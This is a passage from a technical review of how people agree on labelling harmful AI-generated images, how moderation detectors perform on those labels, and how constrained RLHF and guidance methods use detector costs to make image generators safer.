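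Women gave slightly higher harm scores than men, and Black annotators gave slightly higher scores than White annotators. A randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher score than a randomly chosen White annotator with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands. The age difference is statistically significant in a dataset of this size but too small to matter.

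Annotator groups differ more when they are defined by a combination of characteristics. Rastogi's team divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everybody else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for annotators aged 18 to 27 and 1.12 for Black annotators, but 1.38 for Black annotators aged 18 to 27. Comparing only age bands, or only ethnicities, would not have shown how distinctive this group was.

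Even so, the highest coefficient the researchers published for any group was only 0.33, among young Black annotators, and the lowest was 0.19. People who shared an age band and an ethnicity still disagreed about most of what the full pool disagreed about, so demographics are a poor guide to how a person will rate a particular picture.

The group names are also imprecise. The "East Asian" group includes people who registered as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asians. A Korean and an Iranian could therefore be in the same group but interpret a picture of Muslims at prayer very differently.

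The researchers ran a simulation to test whether these differences would change any decisions. For each group, they drew five annotators from the group and five from outside it, averaged each panel's scores and compared the verdicts. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs that only one of the panels flagged in at least half of the draws. Panels of Black, Latinx and South Asian annotators each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pairs that outsiders passed, or about 5% to 6% of the total. White panels passed 17 that outsiders flagged. For most pairs, the panel's ethnicity didn't reliably reverse the verdict, but across a million similar pictures it would change tens of thousands of decisions.

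### Bias, explicit content and violence

DIVE contains 450 pairs for bias, 300 for explicit content and 250 for violence. For each pair, Rastogi's team compared the majority vote of the policy annotators with the outputs of two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three results were "unsafe" for only 88 pairs. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Verdicts | Bias | Explicit | Violent |
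|---|---|---|---|
| All three "unsafe" | 16 (3.6%) | 51 (17.0%) | 21 (8.4%) |
| All three "safe" | 307 (68.2%) | 115 (38.3%) | 87 (34.8%) |
| Mixed | 127 (28.2%) | 134 (44.7%) | 142 (56.8%) |

The three verdicts matched for 72% of the bias pairs, nearly always on "safe". This doesn't make bias the easiest type to judge, because the 637 annotators often saw harm that the policy annotators and classifiers had passed. The count of 16 is low partly because ShieldGemma has no category for stereotypes or hate, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out. It could flag a bias pair only if something else in the picture triggered it.

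For violence, the difference between trained and untrained people was reversed. An earlier paper on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), reports that the wider pool did not see violence in many of the pictures that policy annotators had called violent. A policy could therefore be both too lenient on bias and too strict on violence, and an average across all types would hide both errors.

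The comparison between types isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers selected 50 pairs for most combinations of harm and topic. They could choose all disputed pairs when a combination had hundreds, but had to take nearly every pair when it had barely 50.

### Eight annotators and five categories

The higher coefficients come from the 2026 study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, in which eight people labelled 1,500 generated pictures, with at least four judging each one. They rated each picture "safe", "mild", "moderate" or "extreme" in each of five categories. Written guidelines described each level. For instance, "mild" meant that the connection to the category "requires interpretation", while "moderate" meant that the harmful content was clearly present.

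The first column of figures in the table is the published Fleiss' kappa. The other two follow from the published distribution of labels.

| Category | Fleiss' kappa | Pictures labelled safe | "Mild" share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.851 | 66% | 16% |
| Sexual content | 0.845 | 88% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 94% | 35% |
| Stereotypes | 0.624 | 88% | 38% |
| Hate | 0.606 | 84% | 57% |

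The annotators found it harder to agree on stereotypes, with a coefficient of 0.624, than on sexual content, with a coefficient of 0.845. Coefficients can differ because one category is rarer than another, but that doesn't explain this gap, since both categories were absent from about 88% of the pictures.

The share of "mild" pictures, shown in the last column, may explain this. Agreement falls as that share rises, and more than half of the pictures with some hateful content were mild. This pattern is partly circular, though. The final label was an average of the individual ratings, so a picture could also be labelled "mild" because some annotators had called it safe and others moderate.

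The annotators disagreed, for example, about a picture of a rally with British flags. Some may have taken the scene for a nationalist march against immigrants, though the flag itself is not hateful. Judgments of another disputed picture depended on whether the viewer recognised a stereotype in the people and setting, and on whether the picture seemed to demean those people. Judging either picture takes much more background knowledge than judging a picture of a severed hand.

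All eight annotators were Greek. They may have agreed about some stereotypes because they had learned the same ones, and they may all have missed others. A person from Lagos might see an insult in a picture that all eight considered harmless, and their shared "safe" label would count as agreement in the kappa.

### Why one figure is 0.24 and the other 0.85

The two studies differ in their images, their annotators' training and their scales. The vote counts from Adversarial Nibbler help separate the effect of the images from the effects of training and scale, because they cover both the original collection and the part used in DIVE.

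Fleiss' kappa measures how often two policy annotators agree about the same prompt-image pair, corrected for chance. If two of the five annotators vote "unsafe" and three don't, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of annotators agree. The observed agreement is the average of that share over all the prompt-image pairs. The calculation below counts "unsure" votes as not unsafe.

| | All 5,219 pairs | The 1,000 pairs in DIVE |
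|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.896 | 0.709 |
| Chance agreement | 0.503 | 0.589 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Annotators with the same training therefore had a kappa of 0.79 on the whole collection and 0.29 on the pairs chosen for DIVE. The first figure is close to those of Giakoumoglou's team for sexual content and self-harm, and the second is close to DIVE's 0.24. The choice of pictures alone could account for most of the gap between the team's results and DIVE's.

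The agreement score of 0.29 is probably a little too low. Rastogi's team used these same votes to choose the pairs, so some pairs were included because one annotator made a mistake. Five new annotators with the same training wouldn't repeat those mistakes and would probably agree somewhat better.

Training may still matter, but these figures can't show how much, because DIVE's annotators gave personal opinions while the eight Greek annotators worked from definitions of what to look for. Two people can agree that a picture shows partial nudity, an example of "moderate" in the Greek guidelines, and still disagree about how harmful it is. A definition lets them choose the same label without resolving that disagreement.

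Finer scales give annotators more ways to disagree. If one annotator rates a picture's harm 1 out of 4 on DIVE's scale and another rates it 2, they disagree. With a safe/unsafe label and a cut-off between 0 and 1, both ratings would count as unsafe and the annotators would agree. How much the finer scale lowers an agreement coefficient depends on whether the formula penalizes small differences less than large ones.

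The annotators' shared background could be a fourth reason for the higher figures. DIVE's results suggest it explains little, since the most cohesive group there reached only 0.33. But a group defined by age band and ethnicity is still very mixed, and eight people from one country may have much more in common.

### When 96% agreement gives a coefficient of 0.56

In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied hateful pictures in which animals or toys stand in for people, as when Nazi propagandists drew Jews as rats. Five annotators labelled 13,124 generated pictures as hateful or not, with at least two judging each one. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.562.

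Putting both figures into the formula for agreement coefficients gives the chance agreement, c:

0.562 = (0.960 − c) / (1 − c)

c = (0.960 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) = 0.398 / 0.438 = 0.91

Two people who labelled at random, but called pictures hateful as often as these annotators did, would have agreed about 91% of the time, because nearly all of the pictures were labelled hateful. If each person called 95% of them hateful, the two would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. With an even mix of hateful and harmless pictures, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 96.0% agreement would give a coefficient of 0.92.

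The alpha of 0.562 and the Greek study's kappa of 0.606 for hate are close largely by coincidence, since hateful pictures made up about 96% of one sample and 16% of the other.

The first two annotators disagreed on 1.8% of the pictures made from a text prompt, 6.6% of those made from a conversation and 8.0% of those made by editing an existing picture. Most disputes concerned ambiguous details, such as a colour or an item of clothing whose hateful intent was unclear. The annotators rarely disagreed about a noose or a slave market. A third annotator settled the 521 disputes and judged 345 of the pictures (66%) hateful.

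Two features of the study made agreement easier. For the text prompts, the researchers collected 792 pictures from an online forum and kept only the 35 scenes that both reviewers considered hateful, which is roughly the opposite of DIVE's method. The annotators also looked at the human version of each scene before labelling the animal version, so they knew which stereotype to look for. Someone who saw a fox in the same costume on social media wouldn't have that help, and the study doesn't measure how often these viewers would notice the insult.

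### Reasons in the comments

DIVE's annotators left 5,372 comments, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Just a strange pic*. A third of the 637 annotators left none, and 90 left more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent a minority of frequent commenters. They still show that annotators can give the same score for different reasons, and that some disagreements aren't about harm.

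The prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" produced a man who seemed to be covered in blood. In 28 responses, annotators gave violence as the reason the picture was harmful, while in four they said it wasn't harmful. One annotator remarked that some people could see it as violent but that the description called for paint. Everybody saw the same red liquid, but they disagreed about whether to believe the prompt. A guideline can settle this by telling annotators whether to judge the picture alone or together with its prompt. The risk of believing the prompt is that a user who wants a bloody corpse can ask for paint.

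For the prompt "A secretary sitting on the table", the generator drew a woman in a provocative pose. The annotators largely agreed that the picture was harmful but disagreed about why. Responses gave sexual content as a reason 19 times and stereotyping 18 times, and only four said the picture wasn't harmful. A dataset that allows one category per picture, like T2ISafety, might label this one sexual by a margin of one response and leave out the stereotyping. Wang's team found that nudity generally tended to outweigh stereotypes in annotators' judgments, perhaps because it is easier to identify.

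**Distorted faces.** The instructions didn't mention picture quality, but some annotators called badly drawn faces scary or disturbing. One wrote that a man was harmless and just had "a bit of a distorted face", while another thought the distortion in a different picture was a sign of pain. Annotators would probably also disagree about the picture of the girl with two mouths at her birthday party. Without a rule for accidental distortions, each annotator has to decide whether a frightening one counts as harm.

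Some annotators judged the prompt as well as the picture. One wrote "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is", and another called a picture fine although the prompt was bad. Two people could therefore agree about both the prompt and the picture and still give different scores. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that DIVE can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the picture. Scoring the two separately would remove this source of disagreement with little extra work.

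The comments also contain reactions that the categories don't cover. Annotators mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent content, but the next largest share concerned pictures that annotators had marked as not harmful.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Annotators generally expected other people to find the pictures more harmful than they did themselves. The table gives Wang and colleagues' average scores, on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), excluding "unsure" responses.

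| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The groups differ less when they judge harm to others than when they judge harm to themselves. The difference between women and men falls from 0.21 to 0.08, and the difference between Black and White annotators falls from 0.39 to 0.19. Part of the disagreement between groups is therefore about how the pictures affect the annotators personally.

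Individual annotators seem to agree more about harm to others than about harm to themselves, too. Wang and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.658 for harm to others and 0.568 for harm to self, where a higher score means more agreement, although they write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves.

A guideline could ask annotators only how other people would react, but their answers would be guesses. A man who isn't bothered by a topless picture might give it a 3 because he wrongly imagines that it would horrify his grandmother. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) note that White women often justified their ratings by the effect on other people, and that this habit may lead annotators to overestimate harm. This observation is based on a language model's summaries of comments from a few groups, so it is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

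Women and non-White annotators reported more harm to themselves, and their greater sensitivity isn't limited to the many pictures that showed people like them. Wang's team tested this by removing 350 sexual and gender-related pairs and comparing women with men again. The gap between harm to self and harm to others was still smaller for women than for men, by almost the same amount. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality made equally little difference to the comparison between White and non-White annotators.

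### Disagreement over pictures and over text

For DICES, an earlier dataset, a varied pool of annotators and a smaller group of experts rated chatbot conversations using a similar method. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) compare those ratings with the ones for pictures. The experts called conversations "unsafe" more readily than the wider pool did, but the difference was often reversed for pictures. For 25% of the pictures, most experts said "safe" but the varied pool found harm. The researchers think this may indicate gaps in the policy, especially for stereotypes.

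Such a gap is plausible because a writer who wants to insult a group usually has to put the insult into words, which a policy can describe. A generator asked for a secretary can add high heels, a short skirt and a suggestive pose that nobody requested, and an annotator checking for nudity and slurs will find neither.

But the way the researchers chose the pictures exaggerates the experts' leniency. A majority of the policy annotators called 53% of the original Adversarial Nibbler pairs unsafe, but only 24% of those in DIVE. The selection rule caused most of that drop because it gave the lowest priority to pairs that every expert considered unsafe. On the full collection, the experts might have looked about as strict as everyone else.

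These figures also don't show that people agree more about one medium than the other. The Greek annotators' 0.845 for sexual pictures is far above the 0.13 from the 2016 study of text excerpts, but DIVE's 0.24 is much closer to it. Pictures may well be easier to judge than text for nudity, which is either visible or not, and harder for stereotypes. To test this, researchers could have the same people judge a set of pictures and written descriptions of the same scenes, with neither set chosen for being controversial.

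### Error to remove or information to keep

One explanation for disagreement is that each picture has a correct label under the policy, and annotators miss it because they are careless or the guideline is vague. Some of the evidence fits. Markov's team found that vague instructions led to inconsistent labels, and comments from DIVE's annotators show that they were answering different questions. Clearer instructions and better screening would remove that kind of disagreement without losing anything useful.

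Screening can also remove honest opinions. Rastogi's team flagged annotators for review if they had chosen "not harmful" more than 35 times, because such people could pass the attention checks without looking at the pictures. But the policy annotators' majority verdict was "safe" for 76% of the pairs. An annotator who agreed with those verdicts on every pair would have chosen "not harmful" for about 38 out of 50 and been flagged. The researchers checked each case by hand, so they may have kept most of the sincere annotators. Removing any by mistake would have made the pool look more sensitive than it was.

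The alternative is to treat disagreement as information about who sees harm and why. A majority vote can hide a harm that only a minority recognises. For example, a picture might repeat an insult known mainly to people from one ethnic group. In a pool of 30 people, one from each of DIVE's groups, six would belong to that ethnicity. Five of the six might recognise the insult, while the other 25 people in the pool see nothing wrong. If a company drew panels of five at random from a large population with the same proportions, at least three members would recognise the insult in only about 3.5% of panels. The rest would pass the picture, and their members would mostly agree with one another.

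However, not everything annotators know or feel should affect a policy. One annotator objected to a picture of suffering animals with the comment "I am vegan- it makes me sad". A researcher who keeps this sincere reaction learns something true about the annotator, but few people would want a supermarket's image generator to refuse pictures of roast chicken because of it. A homophobic annotator could just as sincerely rate a picture of two men kissing as completely harmful. Keeping the disagreement preserves these views along with the valuable ones, so somebody still has to decide which views should affect the policy.

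Annotators disagree for different reasons in different categories. For sexual content and gore, annotators who have written definitions agree well, and most of the remaining differences are probably slips or borderline cases that a better rule could settle. A majority vote therefore loses little information. For stereotypes and hate, the annotators who disagree may know something the others don't, and a majority vote can wrongly treat their labels as errors. Researchers should keep the individual labels for these categories, along with each annotator's reason and relevant background. They can still calculate a majority later, and they would have no way to recover this information if they kept only the majority label.

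Having annotators rate the same pictures again a month later would help distinguish random slips from settled opinions, because the slips would mostly change and the opinions would mostly stay the same. An annotator who changes her mind about half of the pictures adds noise, whichever group she belongs to.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a language model could substitute for a varied pool of annotators by asking a small version of Google's Gemma model to answer as, for example, a South Asian woman over 44. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the model and the annotators ranked the pictures, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. Tau was 0.02 without the demographic description and 0.23 with it. But only the prompt with the description explained that a rating of 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so that explanation may have caused the improvement.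 Even 0.23 is too weak for the model to stand in for annotators of any group.

### Likenesses, minors and artistic style

None of these studies had a separate category for real people's likenesses, sexual depictions of minors or artistic style, so they provide no coefficients to compare with those for gore or hate. DIVE also provides little evidence about disability, because only ten of its prompts mention a disability or ability and the researchers didn't recruit annotators by whether they were disabled.

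Researchers could measure how often annotators recognise the same person in a generated likeness, but recognition depends on fame. If a nurse's former boyfriend generated a picture of her in a swimsuit, probably none of the annotators would recognise her, and their agreement would mean little. Agreement about whether she consented would mean even less, because the picture contains no evidence of consent.

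The law prevents most researchers from collecting labels for sexual images of minors, but they could lawfully ask annotators to estimate the ages of generated people in ordinary clothes and settings. That would show how much annotators disagree about whether someone looks 17 or 19, though their estimates might change in a sexual scene.

Agreement about artistic style would depend largely on who the annotators are. Picture-book illustrators might disagree over whether a generated hedgehog copies Axel Scheffler's style or only belongs to the same tradition. People who had never seen his books would probably all label the hedgehog harmless, and so agree more often than the illustrators.

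## From labels to detectors and training penalties

A detector learns a harm category from labelled examples, so it picks up the gaps and disputes in the labels along with the definition. Developers use detectors to block finished images and can also use them to penalise a generator during training. A generator trained this way learns to avoid what the detector flags, which may differ from what the definition covers.

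### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of detectors on real and generated pictures. They searched for 158 keywords in LAION-5B, a large collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures. Three of the researchers then labelled the results using the 11 categories of OpenAI's policy for DALL-E. After they dropped the unclear pictures, about 10,000 remained, of which half were AI-generated and 40% were unsafe. The annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47, so some of the detectors' apparent errors are probably on pictures that people would also disagree about.

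The team tested five conventional classifiers, including Q16 and NudeNet, and three general-purpose models that accept pictures and text. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, did best overall. The table gives F1 scores.

| Category | Best conventional classifier, all pictures | GPT-4V, real pictures | GPT-4V, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.785 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
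| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Deception | 0.652 | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Political | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | 0.897 | 0.701 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Health | 0.498 | 0.405 | 0.621 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| Spam | None covers it | 0.718 | 0.171 |

Some of the differences in F1 between real and generated pictures may arise because the two sources contain different shares of hateful pictures, rather than because of how the pictures look. F1 tends to fall when hateful pictures are rarer.

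Of the two best detectors of hate, GPT-4V caught more hateful pictures, but Q16 wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Their published error rates imply that about 16 in every 100 pictures in the hate test were hateful. GPT-4V would catch 14 of those 16 but also flag 36 of the 84 harmless pictures. Q16 would catch 11 and flag 14 harmless ones. In the full test, both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, some of which showed tattooed swastikas.

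GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether a picture was safe or unsafe. Adding the category's definition raised the score to 0.68, and also telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. Part of its error therefore came from applying a different policy rather than from misreading the picture.

Classifiers trained on photographs often missed nudity and violence in artistic styles. Qu and colleagues tested this by turning unsafe photographs into oil paintings and into grids of smaller pictures. Accuracy generally fell as the painting effect got stronger or the grid got finer. The test used only 17 photographs, all of which the classifiers had already labelled correctly, so accuracy could only fall. The researchers also counted a painted nude as unsafe whenever the original photograph was, but under a policy that exempts art, some of these misses would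 be correct decisions.

### Commercial moderation tools in 2026

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 1,500 generated pictures that their eight annotators had labelled. The next table gives each tool's precision (the share of flagged pictures that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful pictures that it flagged) at a threshold of 0.5.

| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
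|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% | 10% / 20% |
| Violence and gore | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% | 59% / 37% |
| Self-harm | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% | 9% / 59% |
| Stereotypes | 5% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 32% |
| Hate | 4% / 4% | 100% / 7% | 22% / 56% |

The paper describes the tools as having high precision and low recall. That description fits OpenAI's tool on sexual content and self-harm, but not ShieldGemma. About 12% of the pictures had some sexual content, so flagging pictures at random would be right about 12% of the time, and ShieldGemma's precision on sexual content was no better than that.

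A detector can have low recall because its threshold is too high, which is easy to fix, or because its scores don't separate harmful pictures from harmless ones, which is not. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful picture scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. OpenAI's tool had 0.95 for self-harm, so it ranked the pictures well even though it caught only about 14 of the 94 harmful ones. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. For stereotypes, all three tools were between 0.46 and 0.49, which is no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not fix them.

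OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no class for hateful or stereotyped pictures, so the researchers used each tool's highest score in any class. This is a poor test of how well the tools recognise hate, but it measures what a developer who relied on them would miss. Rekognition's perfect precision on hate comes from only about 17 flagged pictures. The published confidence interval runs from 100% to 100% because the method resamples those same pictures, none of which was a false alarm. The true precision could be nearer 80%.

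The choice of labels also lowered recall, because pictures with "mild" harm counted as harmful. These made up more than half of the hateful pictures. A tool that passed a mildly suggestive picture may have been following its own policy, but the result still counted as a miss.

If a developer penalised a generator each time OpenAI's tool flagged a picture at the 0.5 threshold, about 96% of hateful pictures would go unpenalised. For self-harm, basing the penalty on the score would work better than basing it on the flag, because the scores still separate harmful from harmless pictures below the threshold.

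### A separate limit for each category

The usual way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the original model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a version for language models in which a reward model scores helpfulness and a separate cost model scores harm. SafeSora's separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgments for videos suit the same design.

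In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the aim is to maximise the expected reward while the expected cost stays at or below a limit d. "Expected" here means the average over the prompts and the outputs that the model produces. The method extends naturally to several kinds of harm, with a cost Cₖ and a limit dₖ for each category k:

maximise E[U] subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ dₖ for every k

U is the usefulness of a picture. To train on this, a developer turns the limits into penalties, each with its own multiplier λₖ, which can't be negative:

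E[U] − Σ λₖ (E[Cₖ] − dₖ)

Training alternates between two steps. The generator changes to increase this total, and then each multiplier changes according to how far its category is from the limit:

new λₖ = max(0, λₖ + η (E[Cₖ] − dₖ))

The step size η controls how fast the multipliers change. If the gore cost is above its limit, the penalty for gore grows until the generator produces less of it. If the cost stays below the limit, the penalty shrinks towards zero and usefulness counts for more.

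An example with two versions of a generator shows what separate limits add.

| | Average gore cost | Average hate cost | Sum | Within a limit of 0.6 for each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| Version B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |

A single penalty on the sum is the same for both versions. Suppose instead that gore and hate have separate limits, both multipliers start at 1, the step size is 0.5 and training has reached version A. The gore multiplier rises to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.15, and the hate multiplier falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 0.75. With these multipliers, the weighted cost is 1.11 for version A and 0.95 for version B, so training now favours B if the two are equally useful.

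Severity is still hard to compare across categories when each category has its own limit. Someone has to choose the limits, and 0.6 for gore may not represent the same amount of harm as 0.6 for hate. But the developer doesn't have to decide how much extra gore to accept in exchange for less hate.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) applies two such limits to models that answer questions about images: one on giving substantive help with harmful requests, and one on refusing harmless requests. The second limit is needed because a model can avoid giving any harmful help by refusing everything. An image generator could do much the same by returning blank pictures, so its usefulness score has to penalise them.

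A generator can meet a limit on average cost and still produce a few very harmful pictures. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a single output as safe if its cost is zero or less, and contrasts this with Safe RLHF's limit on expected cost. If nine pictures each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0, so the generator meets a limit of 0 even though one picture in ten is very harmful. *Safe RLHF* uses the average because guaranteeing safety for every possible output is difficult.

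*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally establish how likely the trained model is to meet even its limit on average cost, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. A later variant called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That addresses the tenth picture more directly. Both methods still rely on the learned cost, so neither can protect against a harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

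### What a learned cost leaves out

A cost model that receives only the picture must give identical pictures identical costs. Suppose two pictures of a woman in a swimsuit look the same, but one shows an actress who signed a contract and the other a nurse who never agreed. If annotators know the facts and label the first safe and the second unsafe, the model's best prediction for both is a cost of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Any cut-off would then allow both pictures or block both, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

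Licences cause the same problem. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes training a small separate network to steer a text-to-image model during generation. The training puts a multiplier on memorisation, meaning the reproduction of training pictures, and treats a picture as memorised if a measure of how strongly the prompt steers generation exceeds 9.0. This measure is a workable stand-in for copying, but it would not change if a company bought a licence.

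**Split labels** blur the cost in another way. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. One part of the training uses comparisons, which teach the model to give the more harmful of two outputs a higher cost. The other part uses safe/unsafe labels, which push the cost above zero for unsafe outputs and below zero for safe ones. If a share p of the annotators label a picture unsafe, the cost that best fits those labels alone is:

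cost = log (p / (1 − p))

| Annotators who say "unsafe" | Best-fitting cost |
|---|---|
| 5 of 30 | −1.61 |
| 15 of 30 | 0 |
| 24 of 30 | 1.39 |
| 29 of 30 | 3.37 |

The penalty rises with annotator agreement, whether or not the harm is severe. A picture of a grazed knee that 29 of 30 annotators recognise as an injury would get a penalty of 3.37, while a badly lit picture of a mutilated body that 24 of them recognise as an injury would get 1.39. The comparisons can partly correct this if annotators agree that the mutilated body is worse.

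They are less likely to help with stereotypes. With 30 annotators per picture, roughly as in DIVE, if only five recognised the insult in a picture, its cost would be −1.61. This negative cost lowers the generator's average, so producing more such pictures would make the limit easier to meet. A majority vote would push the cost lower still. Training a separate cost model for each group of annotators, with its own limit, would stop the other 25 from outvoting the five. It would also require many more labels from each group, and somebody would have to decide which groups get a limit.

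### When one safeguard weakens another

Adding categories to a safeguard can make it worse at each of them. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) varied the list of concepts that SLD steers a picture away from during generation, and measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 still produced a harmful picture.

| Concepts to steer away from | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
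|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from everything was better than no steering, but on sexual prompts it lost most of the benefit of steering away from sexual content alone. Steering away from hate alone raised the harmful share of pictures from sexual prompts by 5.2 percentage points. This increase is weaker evidence than the lost benefit, because the percentages are consistent with only 500 pictures per test, and with so few, a difference of that size could be partly chance. However, Xiang and colleagues report similar problems with other generators and keyword lists.

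Their explanation is that each category has its own direction in the generator's internal representation, and these directions can conflict. As a simplified example, suppose the direction away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction away from another harm is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), so the push away from sexual content falls from 1 to 0.2. With seven categories, more of the push can cancel out.

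The proposed remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), chooses one category at a time. When combined with SLD, it works as follows at each step of generation:

1. The program calculates the direction in which each category's keywords would pull the picture.
2. It compares each of these with the direction in which the user's prompt pulls the picture, using cosine similarity.
3. It steers away from the closest category and ignores the others until the next step.

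On prompts from T2VSafetyBench, this reduced the share of harmful pictures from 25.2% with ordinary SLD to 9.8%. On I2P prompts the drop was smaller, from 12.7% to 10.2%. Image quality hardly changed. Having GPT-4o choose a category from the prompt beforehand was less effective, perhaps because the choice couldn't change during generation.

Choosing one category suits prompts with one dominant harm. If a prompt describes an assault under a racist banner, CASG might switch between violence and hate or neglect one of them. The test might not reveal the neglect, because it used Q16 and NudeNet to identify harmful pictures. Q16's F1 for hate on generated pictures was only 0.336 in UnsafeBench, and NudeNet doesn't cover hate.

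CASG acts during generation and leaves the model unchanged, so these results don't show that separate training penalties would conflict in the same way. If they did, separate limits would at least make the conflict visible. Suppose reducing gore pushed sexual content above its limit. The multiplier on the sexual-content penalty would then grow. Both penalties could keep growing until the generator met both limits by making dull or nearly blank pictures, and the developer would have to decide whether to relax a limit.

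### Detectors that take the policy as input

A company that changes its definition of nudity would normally have to relabel images and retrain both its detector and its cost model. LlavaGuard avoids some of this by taking the policy as text. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., CVPR 2026) tests how well such detectors handle policies they weren't trained on.

Researchers took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and edited out the violation, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the 62 pairs of original and edited pictures under five policies. Every picture was safe under the most permissive policy, while 59% were unsafe under the strictest, which forbade even kissing.

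Their own detector, SafeGuard-VL, learns in two stages, first to describe harmful pictures in detail and then to judge pictures under a written policy, with a reward for each correct verdict. On UnsafeBench, which has one fixed policy, the full version scored 72.2 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for the model it was built on. Across the five policies, the best published version, which skipped the first stage and trained on edited pairs, scored 49.4, compared with 48.7 for the original model. That gain is negligible with so few pictures. The training made the detector much better at recognising harmful pictures under a fixed policy but barely improved its ability to follow a new one.

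Training on one extreme policy gave worse results. A model trained on examples labelled under the most permissive policy classified everything as safe, so it scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *PolicyShiftGuard* by pairing each training picture with two policies, one that allows it and one that forbids it, and training the detector to give a higher "unsafe" score under the second. Since the picture is the same both times, the detector can succeed only by using the policy.

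Their labels also separate what a picture shows from whether it is allowed. Three AI models recorded visible facts, such as exposed nudity, a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy's rules to the majority answer. All three models gave the same answer on 97.5% of the facts, but they may share mistakes. People who judged test samples without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

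The test set pairs 265 pictures with sets of policies to make 2,000 combinations. The "policy shift score" in the table gives credit only when a detector correctly changes its verdict on a picture when the policies change.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar kinds of policy | Accuracy, new policies | Policy shift score, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL (second stage only) | 55.8% | 51.0% | 4.0 |
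| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is far better than SafeGuard-VL at changing its verdict to fit the policy, but its accuracy drops by 16 points on new policies, where Gemini does better. PolicyShiftGuard takes 0.16 seconds per picture, compared with about 6 seconds for Gemini. That speed matters to a service that checks millions of pictures, and it would matter in training, where the detector has to score every picture the generator makes. But PolicyShiftGuard is only 70% accurate on a new policy, so the generator would learn many of the detector's mistakes along with the policy.

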